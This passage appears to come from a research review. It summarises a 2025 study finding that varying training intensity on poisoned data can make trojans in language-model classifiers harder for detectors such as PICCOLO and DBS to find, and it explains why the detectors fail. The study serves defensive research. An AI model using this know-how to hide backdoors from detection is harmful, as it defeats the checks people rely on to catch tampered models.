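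Experiments on language models also show that a bigger change to a model need not make its trojan easier to find. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how intensively they trained text classifiers on poisoned data and tested them with PICCOLO, DBS and a weight-based detector. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both lighter and heavier training than usual made trojans harder to detect. Heavier training moved the weights further from those of a clean model, but the weight-based detector had not been trained on networks like these. Heavier training also left little gradient around the trigger for a search to follow, as low tolerance would.
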